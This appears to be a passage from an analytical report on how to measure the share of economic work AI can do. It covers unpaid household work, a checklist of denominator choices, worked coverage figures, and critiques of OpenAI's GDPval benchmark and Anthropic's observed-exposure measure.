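Robots in China have shown more independence, but in easier conditions. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a robot that fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes, but in a model apartment, which is a much weaker test than a stranger's kitchen. The article also reports that the first 100 robots had already entered household testing, while China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026), published the next day, reports that the 100-home trial would start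 in the third quarter. Results from ordinary homes would be much better evidence than either report. Experts quoted in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (August 2026) expected wider adoption to take years.

### Paperwork and planning

Chatbots have probably improved faster than the experts expected at tasks such as teaching a child, planning meals and filling in forms. Most of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues studied were unrelated to work, but many weren't about housework either, so they don't show how much household time AI saves.

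Household organisation and planning also takes up little time. In the American diaries, it averages about eight minutes a day as a main activity, or roughly 4% of unpaid work. Even if the true figure is twice that, a chatbot that did all of it would cover less than a tenth of unpaid hours. Homework help and online shopping would add to that share. But cooking, cleaning, laundry and physical care take up far more time, so AI can't cover most unpaid work without capable robots.

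### When unpaid work raises coverage

Combined coverage always lies between AI's coverage of paid work and its coverage of unpaid work, so adding unpaid work lowers it only while AI can do less of that work than of paid work. A higher price for unpaid hours moves combined coverage closer to AI's coverage of unpaid work. In the invented economy, adding unpaid work stops lowering combined coverage once AI can do 56.5% of it, which is above the average expert's ten-year forecast but below the most optimistic one. On the evidence from 2026, AI is still far better at office work than at housework, so for now including unpaid work should lower any estimate that gives a lot of weight to office jobs.

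The wage assumed for an unpaid hour can also change how much of the work AI counts as able to do, because the pass rule requires AI to cost no more than a person. A parent charges nothing, so no machine could meet that requirement unless the parent's time is given a wage. Suppose robots could do another 40% of the unpaid work well, without a human pilot, for $30 an hour. If a parent's hour is valued at $16, the robots are too expensive and coverage stays at 44.4%. If it is valued at $37, the robots pass, which brings AI's share of the unpaid work to half and raises coverage to 53.6%.

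A housekeeper's wage is the better default for both purposes, since it is roughly what a family would have to pay someone to do the same work. It probably undervalues skilled care, so an analyst should also report the result using specialists' wages.

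## Auditing published measures, with a full worked comparison

How to price unpaid work is the last of the choices that determine coverage. These choices form a checklist for any claim that AI can do some share of the economy's work.

| Item | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Unit | Does the claim count tasks, projects or whole jobs? If jobs, how much of a job must AI be able to do? |
| Weight | Does every unit count equally, or in proportion to workers, hours or money? |
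| Value base | If money, is it pay, total output or benefit to people? |
| Year | Which year's jobs and prices does the claim use? |
| Boundary | Does it include physical work, work that buyers want a human to do, and unpaid work? |
| Place | Does it cover one country or the world? If the world, how does it convert wages? |
| Pass rule | Whom must AI match or beat, at what cost and with how much supervision? |

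Everything except the pass rule describes the denominator.

### Eighteen figures for one economy

AI has the same abilities in every row of the next table. The standard case weights paid work in one country by wages before automation, and its result is 56.5%. The second column lists the checklist items that differ from the standard case.

| Denominator | Item changed | Coverage | Above half? |
|---|---|---|---|
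| Spending on work after AI cuts its price by 90% | Year | 11.5% | No |
| Hours, with a poorer neighbour | Weight, place | 16.2% | No |
| Hours, with unpaid work | Weight, boundary | 30.0% | No |
| Total output | Value base | 33.9% | No |
| Wages, with unpaid work at $37 an hour | Boundary | 35.6% | No |
| Wages at purchasing power parity, with a poorer neighbour | Place | 36.0% | No |
| Occupations in which AI can do at least half the work | Unit, weight | 40% | No |
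| Wages at market exchange rates, with a poorer neighbour | Place | 43.3% | No |
| Wages, with unpaid work at $16 an hour | Boundary | 44.4% | No |
| Workers | Weight | 44.5% | No |
| Hours | Weight | 46.3% | No |
| Wages, corrected for transfers and underpaid nursing | Value base | 48.9% | No |
| Wages, after ten new jobs checking AI's work appear | Year | 49.5% | No |
| Wages, with both corrections and free digital services | Value base | 54.3% | **Yes** |
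| **Wages (standard case)** | | **56.5%** | **Yes** |
| Wages, without pay for human presence | Boundary | 60.4% | **Yes** |
| Wages for cognitive work only | Boundary | 74.3% | **Yes** |
| Wages in the two office occupations only | Boundary | 87.4% | **Yes** |

Only five of the eighteen figures are above half, but that count means little because it depends on which choices were included. It is more useful to compare how much each choice changes the result. Changing the year lowers the standard case by 45 points, and counting only the two office occupations raises it by 31. Adding a poorer country lowers the figure for hours by 30 points. Switching between workers and hours changes the result by less than two points. Someone with time to check only a few items should therefore start with the year, the boundary and the place.

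### How much of the economy GDPval represents

OpenAI released its benchmark GDPval in September 2025 to test models on "economically valuable tasks", a phrase close to the wording of its Charter. The researcher Tejal Patwardhan called GDPval "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI" in Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025).

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the 44 occupations in *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP. This threshold excluded construction, farming, and hotels and restaurants. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs most of its members, then picked the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector, except retail, which supplied only four. They had GPT-4o label every O*NET task as digital or not, and counted an occupation as mostly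 digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the job, with more weight on the tasks that O*NET rates as important, relevant and frequent.

The nine sectors produce about 76% of GDP, but the 44 occupations earn only $3 trillion a year. The American wage bill in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey for May 2025 is about $10.8 trillion, so their share is:

3 ÷ 10.8 = **28%**

A perfect score on GDPval could show AI doing at most 28% of American work, measured by pay. The true share is probably slightly higher, because the $3 trillion comes from the previous year's survey. To reach half, AI would also have to do about 31% of the work in the occupations GDPval doesn't test.

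Even 28% overstates GDPval's coverage, because it counts everything that people in the 44 occupations do. Registered nurses, who together earn $323 billion, and supervisors of police officers both passed the 60% rule, but GDPval tests only the work they do on a computer. If digital tasks accounted for 60% of the pay in all 44 occupations, the ceiling would be 17%.

The tasks in the benchmark are also only a sample of what these people do on their computers. According to an appendix, GDPval touches 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks, or 14%. The 1,470 are presumably the tasks of the 44 occupations, since O*NET lists roughly 19,000 in total. The 14% is for the public set of 220 GDPval tasks, five for each occupation. The full set has 1,320 tasks and presumably touches more of the O*NET tasks.

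| Description of GDPval | Share |
|---|---|
| Sectors it draws on, by GDP | 76% |
| O*NET "work activities" that the public set touches | 63% |
| Pay in its 44 occupations, as a share of the American wage bill | 28% |
| The same, if 60% of that pay is for digital tasks | 17% |
| The same 28%, counting only O*NET tasks that the public set touches | 4% |

The work activities in the second row are 41 broad headings, such as analysing data, so a test can touch most of them while leaving out most tasks. The last row multiplies 28% by 14%, as if every O*NET task were worth the same. The result understates what an AI with a perfect score could do, since an AI that can write one kind of legal memo can probably write others. But GDPval systematically leaves out work that requires talking to other people, using a company's own software or knowing things nobody has written down, and AI may be worse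 at such work than at the tasks GDPval includes.

The 28% ceiling limits only what the score can show. A model with a perfect score could probably do a good deal of desk work outside the 44 occupations too.

### Weights and grading in GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues valued each task by multiplying the hours a professional would need by the median hourly wage in that occupation. In the public set, the values range from about $13 to $4,114, with a median of $175. The headline score counts every task equally regardless of its dollar value, as the Remote Labor Index does with freelance projects.

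Because every occupation has five public tasks, the score also gives every occupation the same weight. General and operations managers earn $477 billion in total, 265 times the $1.8 billion that concierges earn, but both occupations count equally. The five occupations with the most total pay earn about 44% of the $3 trillion and supply 11% of the tasks. The five real estate occupations also supply 11% of the tasks but earn only 2% of the pay. Real estate qualified as the largest sector by GDP, partly because GDP includes the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes.

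In the 2025 tests, the models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours and worse as tasks got longer. Longer tasks tend to be worth more, so weighting by value would probably have lowered the scores.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience adapted the tasks from their own work. For the public set, each model attempted each task three times. Experts in the same occupation then compared each attempt with a professional's version, without being told which was which, and either chose the better one or called it a tie. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Pairs of human graders agreed about 71% of the time.

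The headline score is the share of comparisons that AI wins or ties. This pass rule differs from the one in the invented economy in several ways:

- **Which human.** AI has to match an experienced professional, which is harder than beating the median worker. The professionals worked without AI, however. When Zeinali and colleagues compared one model with experts who used AI, it matched them only about half as often.
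- **Ties.** A tie counts as a success, though the Charter requires AI to "outperform" humans.
- **Instructions.** AI gets a complete brief. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the briefs to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.
- **Cost.** The headline score leaves it out. GPT-5's attempts cost 474 times less than an expert's work. If an expert checked each attempt and redid the ones that fell short, the whole process was only 1.18 times cheaper than having the expert do everything.

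Other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost and most often rated its work acceptable but not as good as the human's. They rated about 29% of it bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. The score therefore understates how often AI produces something usable, but it doesn't measure how much damage the worst failures could do.

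### GDPval scores since 2025

The best model in the original tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best score, 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.3%.

Multiplying GPT-5.5's score by the ceilings converts it into a share of American work. The share is 24% if the tasks represent everything the 44 occupations do (84.9% × 28%), and 14% if they represent only the digital 60% of that work (84.9% × 28% × 60%). Both results assume that AI does equally well in high-paying and low-paying occupations.

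OpenAI's later announcements moved away from this comparison with humans. The announcement *GPT-5.6* (July 2026) includes results from a version of the test run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models, but gives them as Elo ratings, which summarise how often one competitor beats another. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 1,748 and GPT-5.5 is rated 1,494, which on the usual scale means that graders would prefer Sol's work to GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is slightly ahead of Sol, at 1,760. The table has no rating for human experts, so these numbers don't show how much human work any of the models can match.

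OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted Greg Brockman's remark about the "AGI era", contain no GDPval score of either kind. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Astra on GDPval tasks and reported that it needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5, but this measures efficiency. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in November, it emphasised other tests of professional work, including Agents' Last Exam. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on that test than its predecessor, at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). GPT-5.5's 84.9% therefore appears to be the latest GDPval score against human experts that OpenAI has published.

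Once models win most comparisons with people, it makes sense to compare them with each other, because a test that nearly every new model passes can't show which is best. But the Charter's definition requires outperforming humans, and a ranking of models doesn't measure that.

### Anthropic's observed exposure

GDPval tests AI on sample tasks, whereas Anthropic's "observed exposure" (2026) starts from what people already use AI for. Anthropic designed the measure to give early warning of which workers AI might displace. It combines the O*NET task lists for about 800 occupations, records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models, and the 2023 task ratings by Eloundou and co-authors.

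The Eloundou ratings estimate whether a language model could make a task at least twice as fast:

- **1** if the model could do so alone
- **0.5** if it would need extra software built around it
- **0** otherwise

A rating of 1 doesn't mean AI can replace the person. If a lawyer drafts a contract in one hour instead of two, the task gets the full rating, though the lawyer still spends an hour on it. An occupation could have a rating of 1 for every task and still need half its human hours.

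Anthropic counts a task if its Eloundou rating is above zero and Claude's records show enough use of it at work. Use that automates the task gets full weight, while use that assists a person gets half weight. Anthropic then averages the tasks in each occupation by the time workers spend on them:

**observed exposure = sum of (share of working time × weight for how people use AI)**

Suppose a clerk spends 40% of the week entering data, 30% writing letters and 30% greeting visitors. Companies have automated the data entry with Claude, people use Claude to help with the letters, and nobody uses it to greet visitors. The clerk's observed exposure is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0, or 55%.

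Anthropic calculates exposure for a group of occupations as an average weighted by number of workers. For computing and mathematics, the average Eloundou rating is 94%, but observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, have no observed exposure.

The gap between 94% and 33% doesn't measure the difference between what AI can do and what it does. The 94% comes from judgements made in early 2023 about speeding up tasks, so it doesn't show what today's models can do without a person. The 33% counts a task once Claude's records show enough use for it, even if most people who do that task never use AI, so it isn't the share of computing work that Claude does.

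Observed exposure can be low for reasons unrelated to ability. The law may require a person to do the task, a firm may not have the right software, or workers may prefer ChatGPT, whose traffic Anthropic can't see. For example, authorising repeat prescriptions has an Eloundou rating of 1, but Anthropic hasn't seen Claude doing it. Zero exposure means only that a worker's tasks appear too rarely in the records. A task rated 0 in 2023 can't count at all, so unless someone updates the ratings, the measure will miss some new abilities even after people start using them.

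These are serious faults in a measure of coverage, but much less serious in an early warning of displacement, because AI can't replace anyone until employers use it. Official forecasts of job growth from 2024 to 2034 are 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional ten points of observed exposure. The forecasts have no such relationship with the Eloundou ratings alone.

Weighting by wages instead of number of workers would probably raise the national average exposure, because workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more, on average, than those with no exposure.

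### A model statement

A claim about "most economically valuable work" can specify every item on the checklist in a short paragraph:

> AI can do at least 50% of paid work in the United States. The unit is the O*NET task. Each task counts in proportion to the time workers spend on it, and each occupation in proportion to its total wages in May 2025. The total includes physical work and work that buyers want a human to do, but not unpaid work. AI can do a task if, without supervision, it does the task better than the median worker did in 2025 and at no higher total cost.

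Other choices are defensible, but a reader who disagrees with one of these can see what to change. Giving a few alternative figures alongside the main one also shows how much these choices affect the result. For the invented economy, the publisher would report 56.5% by wages, 46.3% by hours, 30.0% by hours with unpaid work, and 11.5% at the prices after automation. The claim of "most" therefore depends on weighting by wages and on using prices from before automation.

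Testing this statement for the real economy would take much more evidence than GDPval provides. Someone would have to test a representative sample of all O*NET tasks, including physical ones, and weight the results by time and pay. Mann's test would use trial hires instead of a sample of tasks, which would be more realistic but slower.

### Common errors

GPT-5.5 matched or beat experienced professionals in about 85% of comparisons, on self-contained computer tasks from occupations that earn 28% of American pay. This doesn't mean that AI can do 85% of economically valuable work. Even a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, had OpenAI published one, couldn't have shown that Astra does most of the economy's work.

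Mixing weights is harder to spot. Suppose AI succeeds at 90% of concierges' tasks and 50% of general managers' tasks. The plain average is 70%, but the average weighted by the two occupations' total pay is just over 50%. Multiplying the plain average by their combined pay would greatly overstate the value of the work AI can do. This error is a real risk with GDPval because, in Zeinali and colleagues' tests, AI matched experts most often in concierge and recreation work, which is among the lowest-paid categories. The estimate of 24% for GPT-5.5 has the same weakness, so it is only a rough guide. Comparing GPT-5.5's 85% with the 33% observed exposure in computing would be worse still, because the two figures differ in units, weights, boundaries and pass rules.

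The most damaging error is to choose the denominator after seeing the result. An AI company could announce that AI does 87.4% of the work in the invented economy, and a sceptic could reply that it does 11.5%, without either making an arithmetic mistake. Medical researchers avoid a similar problem by registering what a trial will measure before it starts. Anyone planning to announce a milestone can do the same by publishing the full statement before testing the AI. If new evidence justifies changing the denominator, they should report the result under both the old and new denominators.
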